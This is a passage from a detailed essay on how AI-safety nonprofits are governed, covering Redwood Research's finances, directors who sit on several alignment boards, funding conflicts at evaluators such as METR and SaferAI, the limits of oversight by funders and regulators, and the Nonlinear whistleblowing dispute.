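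Redwood's 2024 return counts two of its three directors as independent. Shlegeris was on the payroll, so the two must be Thomas and Bartram. In 2023 Redwood had reported Thomas's Constellation salary as pay from a related organization, which would have ruled him out as an independent director. For 2024 it reported no related organizations. Constellation paid Thomas about $275,000 that year, according to Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc*. The new classification may be legally correct, but only Bartram looks independent in the ordinary sense.

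Redwood has several of the safeguards that the tax form asks about. It keeps minutes, bases its chief executive's pay on an outside study and requires annual disclosure of conflicts. Its outside directors reportedly work two hours a week, compared with 15 minutes at the Alignment Research Center. But the conflict policy, as the return summarizes it, covers deals in which a director or officer has a financial interest. That might include Thomas and Constellation, but wouldn't obviously include Karnofsky or Cotra, whose conflict was that they worked for the funder.

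Open Philanthropy may also have kept a link to the office. Constellation's returns for 2023 and 2024 list an unpaid person named Eli Rose, and an Open Philanthropy employee of the same name served on Effective Ventures' American board. Lucido Data gives no titles, so the listing alone doesn't establish that he was a director of Constellation.

### The year with almost no revenue

Redwood's returns confirm that its revenue almost vanished in 2024.

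| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9 million | $2.3 million | $11.6 million |
| 2022 | $12.0 million | $12.8 million | $10.9 million |
| 2023 | $10.0 million | $12.6 million | $8.3 million |
| 2024 | $0.02 million | $2.9 million | $6.5 million |

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* presents the fall as a sign of how fragile the field's funding is, but concedes that the return doesn't show whether a funder made a deliberate decision, a grant ended or priorities changed.

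Part of the explanation is that Constellation had left and now raised its own money. Its revenue rose from $6.0 million in 2023 to $12.6 million in 2024. Accounting rules also make grant income uneven. Redwood uses accrual accounting, under which a charity generally records a firm multi-year pledge as income in the year the donor makes it. A charity can therefore report high income one year and very little the next, even if it spends at a steady rate.

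Redwood also needed less money. Its spending, excluding the grants it passed on, fell from about $7.5 million in 2023 to $2.2 million in 2024, when it reported six employees. Its net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered almost three more years at that rate. Its cash rose slightly during the year, from $5.6 million to $6.1 million, apparently because it had settled most of its accounts with Constellation.

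The same figures are consistent with very different accounts of oversight. Open Philanthropy might have concluded that Redwood had grown too fast and withheld money until it shrank, in which case oversight worked, though rather late. It might have seen that Redwood had ample reserves and didn't need a grant. Or Redwood's leaders might have decided to cut the staff themselves, and the board and the funder merely agreed.

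The break didn't last. Good Ventures lists a later grant of $1.1 million for Redwood's collaborations with outside researchers, and the $36 million from Coefficient Giving, by far the largest grant, followed in November 2025. As far as the returns show, the funder's last employee on Redwood's board had left more than a year before the $36 million grant. This counts against the money having depended on a board seat, though personal ties and a shared office could have continued after the employee left.

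Redwood also had a longer record by then. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* describes its advice to Anthropic and Google DeepMind and its work on AI control, which means keeping AI systems safe even if they try to evade their safeguards. Open Philanthropy may simply have been rewarding that record with the later grants. The record can't show whether Open Philanthropy was careful in 2021 and 2022, when Redwood had hardly any record to judge. The funder's internal assessments and the board's minutes from those years might show this, but neither organization has published them.

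## Directors and personal ties shared between organizations

Redwood's directors have also tied it to other charities. Christiano was running the Alignment Research Center (ARC) when he served as Redwood's secretary, and Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's current chief executive, now sits on ARC's board. Each of these ties is an interlock, meaning that one person sits on the boards of two organizations, or sits on the board of one and works for the other. Interlocks are legal and common, and a single one seldom matters much. But when boards have only three or four members, a few people can connect a large part of a field.

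### Counting the ties

Suppose five charities, A to E, have three directors each. Ruth sits on the boards of A, B and C, and Sam sits on the boards of C and D. Every other director has one seat. Ruth and Sam fill five of the fifteen seats and ten other people fill the rest, so there are twelve directors in all.

| Charity | Shared directors | Tied to |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ruth | B, C |
| B | Ruth | A, C |
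| C | Ruth, Sam | A, B, D |
| D | Sam | C |
| E | None | None |

A common measure is density, the share of possible pairs of organizations that have a director in common. Five charities make ten pairs, and four of those pairs share a director, so the density is 40 percent. Only two of the twelve directors have more than one seat, but someone with *k* seats creates *k*(*k* − 1)/2 ties, so two seats create one tie, three create three, and four create six. Ruth's three seats create three of the four ties, so if she left all her boards, only the tie between C and D would remain.

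The density figure doesn't show that C has three ties and E has none. It also leaves out indirect connections. A and D share no director, but news from D can reach A through C's board. The figure also depends on what the researcher counts. If E's chief executive joined D's board without having a seat on E's own, D and E would be a fifth connected pair only if the researcher counted employees as well as directors.

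### A deal between A and C

C has spare office space, and A wants to rent eight desks. Ruth owes loyalty to both charities, which have opposing interests in the rent, so she can't bargain for either and withdraws from the decision at both. That leaves two directors at A, and Sam and a third director, Tess, at C. At each charity, both remaining directors must attend and agree, so the deal is delayed if any of the four is on vacation.

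Then D asks for the same desks. Sam directs D, so he has to withdraw from C's decision too. Tess can't decide alone, even if C's bylaws count Ruth and Sam toward the quorum. C can't choose between two charities that want to rent its desks, although nobody has behaved badly or stands to make money.

C could have avoided this by setting a price per desk and a rule for waiting lists before anyone applied. It could also have added two directors with no other seats. Then Tess and the two new directors could have decided without Ruth and Sam.

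### How shared directors affect decisions

Most of the time A and C aren't negotiating, and Ruth is useful to both. If A finds out that its insurance doesn't cover research visitors, she can suggest that C check its own policy that week. She has to keep each charity's confidences, but much of what directors learn isn't confidential. C's staff may also lend A an engineer without much paperwork, because they know Ruth would hear if A treated the engineer badly.

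Research gives some support to the idea that board ties help nonprofits cooperate. Guo and Acar (2005), in *Understanding Collaboration Among Nonprofit Organizations*, surveyed 95 urban charities and found that those with more board links to other nonprofits were more likely to collaborate formally, for example through joint programs, rather than only informally. But the survey can't show that the board links came first, since charities that already work together may well invite each other's people onto their boards. Charities in education and research were also less likely to formalize their collaborations, so the finding may apply only weakly to alignment research.

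Researchers have studied companies much more. In *Agents Without Principles?*, Davis (1991) found that large American companies were more likely to adopt a poison pill, a defense against hostile takeovers, if they shared directors with companies that already had one. A shared director can spread a sound conflict-of-interest policy from one charity to another as easily as a bad practice.

Sharing a director also makes charities more likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose that A, B and C each consider hiring the same unsuitable manager, and that any one director who checks references has a 30 percent chance of missing the problem. If three different directors check independently, the chance that all three charities miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 percent. If Ruth does all the checking and relies on the same impression each time, the chance is 30 percent. The expected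 number of bad hires is 0.9 either way, but if Ruth misses the problem, all three charities make the bad hire and none of them can warn the others.

A director with several seats may also be slow to challenge people. If Ruth pushes to dismiss A's chief executive, she will still meet that person's friends at B and C. When people take turns overseeing each other, both have a reason to be gentle, because each may be overseen by the other again. Christiano was a director of Redwood until June 2023, while Shlegeris was one of its executives. Shlegeris is now one of the two people on ARC's board who oversee Christiano. Neither man is known to have gone easy on the other, and each probably understands the other's work better than most possible directors would.

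Directors who sit on several boards can also have too little time for each. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, found that companies performed worse when most of their outside directors held three or more board seats, and that these boards were less likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. A seat at a small charity takes fewer hours than a company directorship, but most people with several seats in alignment also have a demanding full-time job running another organization.

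### A sample of the alignment field

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a research center and shared office, has six trustees, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. They include Ryan Kidd, who runs the training program MATS; Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI; and Connor Campbell, who joined in March 2026 and also chairs BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. In August 2025, Gleave's personal website listed two more board seats, at the evaluator METR and at the Safe AI Forum.

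MATS's profile of Josh Jacobson describes him as a MATS board member and as chief operating officer of the Future of Life Foundation, the sister charity of the Future of Life Institute. The profile was online in early October 2026, but he wasn't among the people MATS listed in late November, so he may have left the board.

| Person | Organizations | Date of the latest page |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | ARC (executive director), OpenAI Foundation | September 2026 |
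| Buck Shlegeris | Redwood (chief executive), ARC | November 2026 |
| Adam Gleave | FAR.AI (chief executive), METR, LISA, Safe AI Forum | August 2025 for METR and the Safe AI Forum |
| Ryan Kidd | MATS (chief executive), LISA | November 2026 |
| Connor Campbell | BlueDot Impact (chair), LISA | November 2026 |
| Josh Jacobson | Future of Life Foundation (chief operating officer), MATS | October 2026 |
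| Michael Aird | Longview Philanthropy (AI program director), MATS | November 2026 |

These seven people connect 11 organizations. Of the 55 possible pairs, 12 (about 22 percent) have a tie, and Gleave's four positions account for half of the ties. The organizations form two groups. ARC links Redwood to the OpenAI Foundation, and the other eight organizations connect through LISA and MATS.

The 22 percent figure doesn't represent the whole field. The sample includes only organizations known to have ties, so it overstates how connected a typical alignment charity is. It also combines pages from different months, so some of these seats may never have existed at the same time. But the figure could also miss ties, because it leaves out people whose roles are uncertain. For example, MATS also profiles Shlegeris, and if he is a director there, the two groups become one.

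LISA has faced something like the choice between A and D. It opened in September 2023 and later announced that its office housed a MATS program, BlueDot, the evaluator Apollo Research and others. If MATS and BlueDot both wanted the same room today, Kidd and Campbell would have to leave the discussion. Four trustees would remain, more than ARC's whole board. A larger board can have several connected members and still make decisions.

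*Meet the people behind FAR.AI* lists three board members: Gleave, Lawrence Chan (secretary) and Sawyer Bernath (treasurer). FAR.AI's home page has also named Bri Treece, so at least one of its pages is probably out of date. Bernath works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and earlier ran the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports research groups, according to FAR.AI's profile *Sawyer Bernath*. Chan once worked at Redwood, according to *Lawrence Chan*. Jacobson was FAR.AI's interim chief operating officer in 2022 and early 2023, and the profile *Josh Jacobson* now lists him as a board advisor, a role that normally carries no vote.

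Past jobs like these aren't interlocks, because the person no longer has any duty to the old employer. They do suggest how boards find their members. A founder who needs a treasurer asks one of the few people who have run operations for a similar group.

METR's board has changed as the organization has become independent. It began as a project within ARC, and Christiano was both its technical advisor and a board member. METR's page *Paul Christiano* now says he is no longer affiliated but gives no date or reason. Its page *Emma Abele* lists her as another board member and says she helped set METR up as a separate nonprofit, has been on leave since February 2025 and still advises it. If she expects to return to a staff job, she would be overseeing her future boss. Gleave has a different possible conflict, because he runs a charity that may apply to the same funders as METR.

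### Christiano at OpenAI

Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's own board. If he had stayed at METR, he would now be a director of both METR and the nonprofit that controls one of the companies METR evaluates.

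Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests advanced AI models. Because of the new role, he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models, including other companies'. If he recused himself only from matters related to OpenAI, he could still help assess its competitors, which would be an obvious conflict. But the broader recusal deprives the center of his experience in evaluating models, which the foundation cited as a reason to appoint him.

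The foundation's announcement described no similar arrangement for ARC. The foundation has begun to fund outside safety research, and ARC would be a natural applicant. If ARC applied, Christiano would have to withdraw from the decisions at both organizations. That would leave Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin at ARC, who would both have to approve the application or any conditions attached to the grant. If Redwood wanted money from the same program, Shlegeris would be helping to decide ARC's bid while running a competitor, and Hoskin might be the only director without a conflict, a position close to Tess's at C.

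Confidential information would be harder to manage. If Christiano learns on the safety committee that one of OpenAI's alignment methods has failed, knowing this might save ARC's researchers months. He can't tell them, but he will still know it when he plans ARC's research.

Christiano hasn't become noticeably quieter about AI companies since joining OpenAI's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, dated September 9, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. In November, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10 percent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He also said that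 AI companies should stop their work on algorithms "right now".

That is good evidence that joining a board doesn't always silence people. It is weaker evidence about how directors behave in the boardroom. Opposing particular colleagues over a particular decision is harder than criticizing an entire industry, and the public can't see which directors do it. OpenAI also knew Christiano's views when it appointed him, and its announcement praised him as an independent voice.

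Christiano's appointment could reassure outsiders in the way Hoffman described in 2017, when Open Philanthropy took its seat. To try to prevent this, Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge all AI developers by behavior that outsiders can verify. Few directors publish such a disclaimer, but it takes so little effort that more of them could.

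### Marriage and investment

A count of shared directors would miss some of the strongest ties in the field. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president and a co-founder of Anthropic. He wrote publicly that Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage. When asked about the money at stake, he replied that Amodei didn't plan to sell or donate all her shares, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights.

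Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Through his marriage, his household's wealth already depended on Anthropic while he helped run Open Philanthropy. In 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for ARC, which then housed the team that became METR and later tested Anthropic's models. This doesn't show that anyone softened a test, but the evaluator would have had reason to care what Open Philanthropy thought, and Karnofsky had a personal reason to care how Anthropic did.

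Jaan Tallinn is an investor in Anthropic and a board member of the Future of Life Institute, which publishes grades of AI companies' safety practices. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and attends its board meetings as an observer. The essay also identifies him as the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on how they manage risk. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and gives input on its rating method, and SaferAI has no published policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. These details come from the essay alone, and some of its other figures are unreliable.

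If the essay is right, an early investor in Anthropic funds SaferAI, which ranks Anthropic against its competitors and has consistently put it first. SaferAI scores companies on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear safety. It has also lowered Anthropic's score, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. The essay reasonably takes this as a sign that the ratings aren't simply friendly. But falling scores don't rule out bias in the ranking, because a method can suit one company's way of working even if every company scores badly. A better test would be to have people with no tie to Anthropic choose the criteria and score the companies again, without knowing their names as far as possible.

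Tallinn has also given large sums to groups that want AI companies to slow down, including the Future of Life Institute. Someone who cared only about his shares would be unlikely to do that. But most readers of a rating can't assess his motives, and stating his investment plainly next to each rating would let them decide how much to discount it.

### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator can depend on a company for money as well as through its directors. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, or gifts made at their direction. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and many individuals. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

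METR's funding rules still leave two gaps. METR makes significant use of free access to the companies' models, for engineering and research as well as for tests, and would presumably have to pay if a company withdrew the offer. Also, METR's ban on donations covers the companies' employees but doesn't mention their investors. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for its recommendations, and in 2025 that fund recommended grants solely on behalf of Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The ban may therefore allow large donations from him while barring even small ones from Anthropic's junior engineers.

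The ban will matter more as employees of AI companies become richer. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which it estimates at up to $37.8 billion. METR couldn't take that money while the founders work at Anthropic. Other evaluators might, and would then depend on donations from people whose company they assess.

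METR also needs permission from AI companies to test their unreleased models. No law requires them to give it, so a company could respond to a harsh report by denying METR access to its next model. The essay is right that METR's broad funding doesn't solve this. Dropping a well-known evaluator after a bad result would make the company look bad, but that protects METR more than it protects a little-known evaluator.

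By contrast, Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. American companies, for example, pay their own financial auditors, but securities rules forbid an auditor to own shares in a company it audits. Payment puts pressure on evaluators to please the client, but it also ends their dependence on donors, who have their own interests.

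The choice has become more urgent since the White House announced on December 3, 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). It isn't yet clear whether those auditors must meet any independence rule, or whether nonprofits will be among them. METR could hardly do paid audits without giving up its refusal of company money, though Apollo's approach would fit such work more easily.

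A rule borrowed from financial auditing would cover an auditor's own shares and fees. It might not cover shares held by the auditor's donors, the auditor's need for free model access, or a director who also sits on the board of the audited company's parent, and these ties may matter most in this field.

### Expertise and insularity

People who defend these overlaps point out that the field is small and few outsiders can judge its research, so a rule against all such ties would leave boards full of people who couldn't tell a weak result from a strong one. In an online discussion of METR, one commenter thought that METR couldn't accurately be called independent, but that no other organization was better placed to do the job.

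Defenders also argue that disclosure makes the ties manageable. One grantmaking fund in effective altruism reasoned that few conflicts should block a grant or force a full recusal, and tried to compensate by being very open about its conflicts. Openness helps, but disclosures in alignment are scattered. A donor checking Gleave's seats would need to combine a British register, his personal website and an old METR page, and would still not know whether the list was current.

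Critics think the problem is wider than any one seat. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes a cycle in which effective altruism sends talented people to AI companies, the companies make them rich, and their money goes to the organizations that evaluate those companies. On this account, nobody has to suppress criticism, because work that AI companies can tolerate is easier to fund. The essay found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants. Coefficient Giving has a conflict-of-interest policy, so the essay goes too far in saying that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence, but the public can't see how well the policy works.

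The cycle is plausible, but the essay mostly shows that the ties exist. Showing their effect would require comparing how often similar proposals won grants when some were friendly to the companies and others were hostile.

Another critic had led an AI policy group that relied on such funders, so he wasn't a neutral observer. He looked through public profiles of the AI safety grantmakers at five funders and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional philanthropy. Most had moved between research, community building and grantmaking within effective altruism. People with such similar careers might overlook the same things even if none of them shared a board.

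Job changes have the same effect over time. Ajeya Cotra, who made grants at Open Philanthropy and sat on Redwood's board until 2024, is now on METR's technical staff. One critic recognized about half of METR's staff as people who had been around the AI safety world for four to eight years. A METR employee had estimated that only two or three staff members worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Both accounts could be roughly right, because people can belong to a social circle for years before anyone in it hires them.

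Expertise in alignment helps directors most when they judge research. They don't need to understand neural networks to notice that a chief executive's pay has doubled, ask why three people resigned, or insist that a conflicted colleague leave the room. LISA's chair, Charles Ciumei, is a senior barrister. He and two other trustees have no ties in the sample, so half the board can still vote when everyone from the field has to step out. ARC could get some of the same protection by adding two directors from outside alignment.

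## Checks from outside the board

When a charity's directors are all friends of the founder or colleagues of its main funder, someone outside the board may have to notice its problems. That could be a funder, a regulator, a reader of its tax returns, an employee or a public critic. Each sees a different part of the charity, and most act a year or more after the trouble starts.

### Grant renewal as a review

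A small research charity usually gets its main grant for one to three years. Some months before the money runs out, the chief executive sends the funder an account of the work so far, a budget and a plan. The funder questions the charity's leaders, asks outside researchers what they think of its results, and compares the charity with other groups that want the same money.

One reader replied to Karnofsky's essay on boards that it was strange to call the board the only check on a chief executive. The reader wrote that large funders have enormous power over small organizations and often investigate them thoroughly, which people complain about a lot. Another reader thought directors had little power in normal times because they can only advise the chief executive until they have to choose a new one.

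A grantmaker who spends two full days on a grant renewal gives the charity more time than each of ARC's outside directors reported for all of 2024. The grantmaker has also seen the budgets of similar groups, and a chief executive who needs the money has to answer the grantmaker's questions properly.

Funders look closely at a nonprofit only when they have a decision to make. If staff lose confidence in the chief executive a month after a two-year grant starts, the next review may be a year and a half away. Paying out more of the money at once also leaves a funder with less to threaten to withhold later.

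Recent accounts from applicants suggest they learn little from these reviews. Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to interest experienced machine learning researchers in AI safety, held calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. About half gave feedback straight afterward, and 78 percent of those said the call had sped up their involvement. In *Arkose is closing*, the team wrote that it had applied to every major funder in the field and several minor ones, had received little or no feedback, and was shutting down for lack of money. Asked why it had been turned down, the team could only guess that funders worried about putting senior researchers off.

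The founder of Coordinal Research, a startup that tried to automate safety research, published his own account in May 2026. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes his complaint that there is "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He described six-month grant cycles in which he heard nothing while he spent his savings. Coefficient Giving turned down his request for $1 million but gave his lack of research experience as the reason. The head of an AI policy group had several conversations with donors and still didn't understand why they wouldn't fund the group.

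The funders may have been right each time. Arkose's survey measured enthusiasm just after a call, and Coordinal's founder admits that a friend couldn't work out how to use his product. But refusing without giving reasons is poor oversight. Arkose's team couldn't tell whether funders thought the work was bad, thought it was risky or preferred something else, so anyone starting a similar project doesn't know what to do differently. Funders say little partly because they are short of staff. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites a review that found only a few dozen AI safety grantmakers worldwide, many of them junior.

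Grantmakers also answer to the people whose money they give away. A charity that has done nothing wrong can lose its funding because a donor loses interest in the field or runs out of money. Redwood lost the $6.6 million that FTX's fund had promised it this way. In 2026 Coefficient Giving described a shift toward creating new grantees itself, by finding a gap, recruiting a founder and starting a project to fill it. A grantmaker who picked the founder has to admit a personal mistake to recommend against renewing the grant.

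Friendships between funders and grantees make it harder for both to be candid. Someone who had worked at charities inside and outside effective altruism thought, with low confidence, that those inside it were unusually deferential to funders. People who defer to a funder are unlikely to tell it that its favorite grantee is badly run.

A funder's review may also miss the charity as a whole. *Who sets my org's agenda*, by ALTER's founder, argues that funders should set the priorities of a charity that exists to carry out a donor's program, but are badly placed to invent a strategy for exploratory research. A retired management consultant described a government agency where each funder watched only its own project. The agency had more than a dozen grants and about twenty administrators who reported to the funders. When a new director asked the administrators for summaries useful to the whole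 department, many refused. City council members sided with the administrators because the reports to funders kept the money coming.

The most serious limit on a funder's oversight is that it can do little except stop paying. It can't dismiss a chief executive, and if it refuses to renew a grant, the researchers lose their jobs along with the person who managed them badly. It could do better by telling the outside directors, while the grant still has months to run, what it has found and whether it would pay for the same work under someone else. The directors already have the power to act on this information but usually lack it.

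### What regulators can compel

A regulator that investigates a nonprofit can see much more than a funder can. A state attorney general can demand emails, bank records and minutes, and can question directors under oath. The IRS begins an examination by asking for documents and can enforce the request with a summons. It can tax an insider who takes an excessive payment 25 percent of the excess, and a further 200 percent if the insider doesn't return it. During a statutory inquiry, the Charity Commission can freeze a charity's bank account or appoint an interim manager to run it in place of its trustees.

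These powers apply to broken laws and breached duties. A chief executive who chooses weak research projects and loses good staff has usually done nothing a regulator could punish.

Regulators also examine very few charities. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the IRS examined about 0.7 percent of tax-exempt organizations in 2013. That figure is old, but the IRS lost about a quarter of its workforce in 2025, so there is little reason to expect it to examine a larger share now.

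State offices are thinly staffed too. The Urban Institute and Columbia Law School surveyed them for a 2016 report and counted about 355 full-time staff for more than a million charities. Attorneys general can act forcefully when the stakes are high, as those of California and Delaware did when they negotiated conditions on OpenAI's restructuring before it went ahead in October 2025. A charity with ten employees rarely gets that kind of scrutiny unless someone complains.

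The Charity Commission regulates about 170,000 charities and has generally opened fewer than 200 statutory inquiries a year, so at most about one charity in a thousand faces a new inquiry in a given year. It also handles thousands of less formal cases, often by writing to the trustees. Regulators tend to step in after a public failure. The commission opened its inquiry into Effective Ventures the month after FTX collapsed. The IRS can act even later, because it generally has three years after a return is filed to charge more tax. It could ask in late 2026 about a payment made in January 2022.

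Auditors examine more charities than regulators do. California requires a charity with revenue of $2 million or more, not counting government grants, to have an independent accountant audit its books every year. An auditor would probably notice a large sum missing from the bank, but wouldn't judge whether the research was worth the money.

### What one tax return shows

Redwood's tax return for 2024 is a good example of what an outsider can learn without anyone's cooperation. It shows that Ajeya Cotra left the board during the year, that Buck Shlegeris was the only paid director, and that Redwood had enough reserves that it was not about to close.

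A reader of the form can't tell whether the directors reviewed Shlegeris's performance, why Cotra left, how many staff resigned or which donors stopped giving. The charity has to state whether it has a written whistleblower policy, but not whether anyone has used it.

The information is also old by the time it appears. The table assumes that Redwood takes every extension the IRS allows.

| Event at Redwood | When it happened | Deadline for the return that covers it | Longest wait |
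|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra left the board | August 2024 | November 2025 | 15 months |
| The year with $22,060 in revenue ended | December 2024 | November 2025 | 10½ months |
| Coefficient Giving gave $36 million | November 2025 | November 2026 | 12 months |

Someone who joined the board in January 2025 might not appear in the public returns for 22 months. Websites that republish the returns may add to the delay.

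Redwood could therefore have filed the return showing almost no revenue in the same month that it received the largest grant in its history. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* came out in mid-2026, more than six months after Redwood received the $36 million, but discussed the drop in revenue without mentioning the new grant. Its revenue figure was correct but no longer reflected Redwood's finances.

British records show changes in who is in charge more quickly. A charity that is also a company has 14 days to report a director's arrival or departure to the companies register, but its accounts can still be nine months old when they appear.

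### Speaking up in an organization of ten

Employees know about problems long before a return or a renewal reveals them. *Resource on whistleblowing and other ways of escalating concerns* (Wise, 2023), part of the reform project that Wise and colleagues ran that year, lists where employees can take a concern. Inside the organization, they can go to managers, human resources or finance staff, or the board. Outside it, they can approach a funder, a government agency or a journalist, or publish an account themselves.

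Some outside checks are specific to effective altruism. The careers charity 80,000 Hours sometimes leaves an organization's vacancies off its job board after hearing concerns about the organization. The organizers of the movement's EA Global conferences might refuse it a booth.

A charity with ten employees lacks most of the internal options. It probably has no human resources department, and whoever keeps the books reports to the chief executive. Anonymity is hard to keep, because only two or three people will have seen whatever the complaint describes. If the chief executive is one of three directors, the employee has to write privately to the other two, whom they may hardly know. Wise also passes on a warning from someone who had investigated corruption elsewhere that a corrupt organization may welcome an internal report, because it then knows whom to fire.

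The law protects workers only in some cases. Britain has fairly straightforward protection for those who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to their employer or the right agency, while American protection varies by state and by type of problem. The main US federal law against discrimination at work doesn't cover employers with fewer than fifteen employees, though California's equivalent covers those with five or more.

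As far as Wise could tell, none of the whistleblowing laws she looked at protected interns, volunteers, or people who went to the media. The laws also didn't seem to protect anyone's reputation, chances of a job with another employer in the field, or future grants, except perhaps for people who had worked for the grantmaker itself. An alignment researcher could therefore win a case against a former employer and still find the field's few funders less willing to support them.

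A ten-person charity's main funder is probably the most practical channel for reporting concerns. A funder is outside the chief executive's control, and Open Philanthropy offered several ways to report concerns about grantees. But the same fear weakens this channel, because the employee may soon be asking that funder for a grant.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team, where Wise worked, also hears complaints, and was handling about 20 a year. In *Notes on an investigation*, a manager on the team wrote that it does not see pursuing justice as its mission. The team can advise other organizations on their decisions, but it may do less than the person complaining hoped, for example if that person won't let it ask the accused for their account. It has no legal power over any charity's board.

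People with concerns about AI safety can now also get confidential advice from the AI Whistleblower Initiative. Good advisers allow for the possibility that a complaint is mistaken. A commenter on the forum copy of *Resource on whistleblowing and other ways of escalating concerns* thought that effective altruism had suffered from both false allegations and missed frauds, and that untrained people are easily convinced by a distressed accuser.

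### The Nonlinear investigation

Two months before Wise's guide appeared, a dispute over a small organization called Nonlinear showed how hard it is for an outsider to investigate a complaint. Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded Nonlinear in 2021 to run small projects in AI safety and effective altruism and to help others start them. Spartz paid for most of it himself, so it depended less on funders' approval than most such groups. By mid-2022, its outside funding included $599,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $15,000 from Open Philanthropy.

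Ben Pace managed a shared office for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong and is separate from the Lightcone Foundation. When Woods applied to visit the office in early 2023, Pace heard that former employees felt Nonlinear had taken advantage of them. He investigated for six months and published his findings that September.

Pace (2023) began *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* by telling readers that he had mostly searched for negative information and wasn't giving a balanced picture. He had read many documents and spent more than 30 hours on calls with 10 to 15 people who had dealt with the founders. He promised confidentiality in most of these conversations. His account centered on two former employees, whom he called Alice and Chloe, and he paid each of them $5,000 of his own money after publication.

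Pace reported that the two employees had lived and traveled with the founders while being paid about $1,000 a month plus expenses, had come to depend on them for money and companionship, and feared retaliation if they spoke. He held Woods and Spartz significantly responsible for the harm and for the employees' silence.

Nonlinear replied in December with the book-length *Nonlinear's Evidence* (2023). It called Pace's claims false, misleading or exaggerations of normal events. It said that Chloe had a written contract, that the whole package was worth about $70,000, and that Alice had lived elsewhere for two of her four months. Pace had written that Woods asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border, but Nonlinear said this was legal medicine from a pharmacy. It accused Alice of a long history of false accusations and published details of her mental health. It also said that Pace had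 refused to look at its evidence.

The blogger Ozy Brennan read both accounts in full and found faults in each. Pace made at least three factual errors. For example, he claimed that Chloe risked jail for driving without a license, but the penalty was a $50 fine. Woods, the main author of the reply, repeatedly put quotation marks around her own paraphrases. Brennan also thought that revealing Alice's stay in a mental hospital was an indefensible way to answer criticism.

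Brennan pointed out that the two sides agreed on the general outline, in which Alice and Chloe received a small stipend plus room, board and expenses, and their employers were also their housemates, friends and mentors. Brennan thought this gave the founders too much control over the two employees, whatever anyone intended. An independent director could have learned enough to question the arrangement by asking how Nonlinear housed and paid its staff, without settling who was lying.

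A writer known as TracingWoodgrains then argued in *Effective Aspersions* (2023) that Pace had been unfair. Pace had agreed a publication date with his sources and told Nonlinear about the article less than a week before that date. About 60 hours before publication, he spoke with the founders for three hours. They said his list of concerns contained fabrications and asked for a week to prove it. Pace and his colleague Oliver Habryka refused, and Nonlinear threatened to sue for libel. Two hours before publication, an acquaintance sent messages disputing one of the claims, but Pace and Habryka decided it was too late to change the text.

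TracingWoodgrains and Habryka wrote a hypothetical version of these events, which TracingWoodgrains put to three journalists. One would have delayed publication. Another said the decision depended on whether the accused could produce evidence quickly. TracingWoodgrains disclosed that both were his bosses. The third, Helen Lewis of *The Atlantic*, said she would be very wary of promising sources a publication date at all.

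Habryka answered that they could never have published under such a standard, and he saw the threat to sue as intimidation. In *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* (2023), Pace explained that Alice and Chloe expected readers to ignore a weak accusation, which would leave Nonlinear free to retaliate quietly. He wanted people to be able to discuss the accusations openly.

The sources' fear was a good reason to protect their names and prepare a strong case, but a weaker reason to refuse the extra week. The founders already knew the article was coming, and the two employees had left more than a year earlier. A week might have allowed more pressure on the sources, but it would also have given Pace time to correct some of his errors before thousands of people read them.

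Few people will take on this kind of investigation. Pace spent about 320 hours on his, and Habryka put the total for Lightcone's staff at close to 1,000. Four people would talk to Pace only if he kept what they said from the community health team, and some expected that sharing information would hurt their chances of funding. Redwood's critics avoided such risks by staying anonymous, but that made some of their claims impossible to check. Pace had no plans to investigate anyone else, though he guessed that Lightcone would let someone do it full-time for around $800,000 a year.

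## Effective Ventures before and after the FTX collapse

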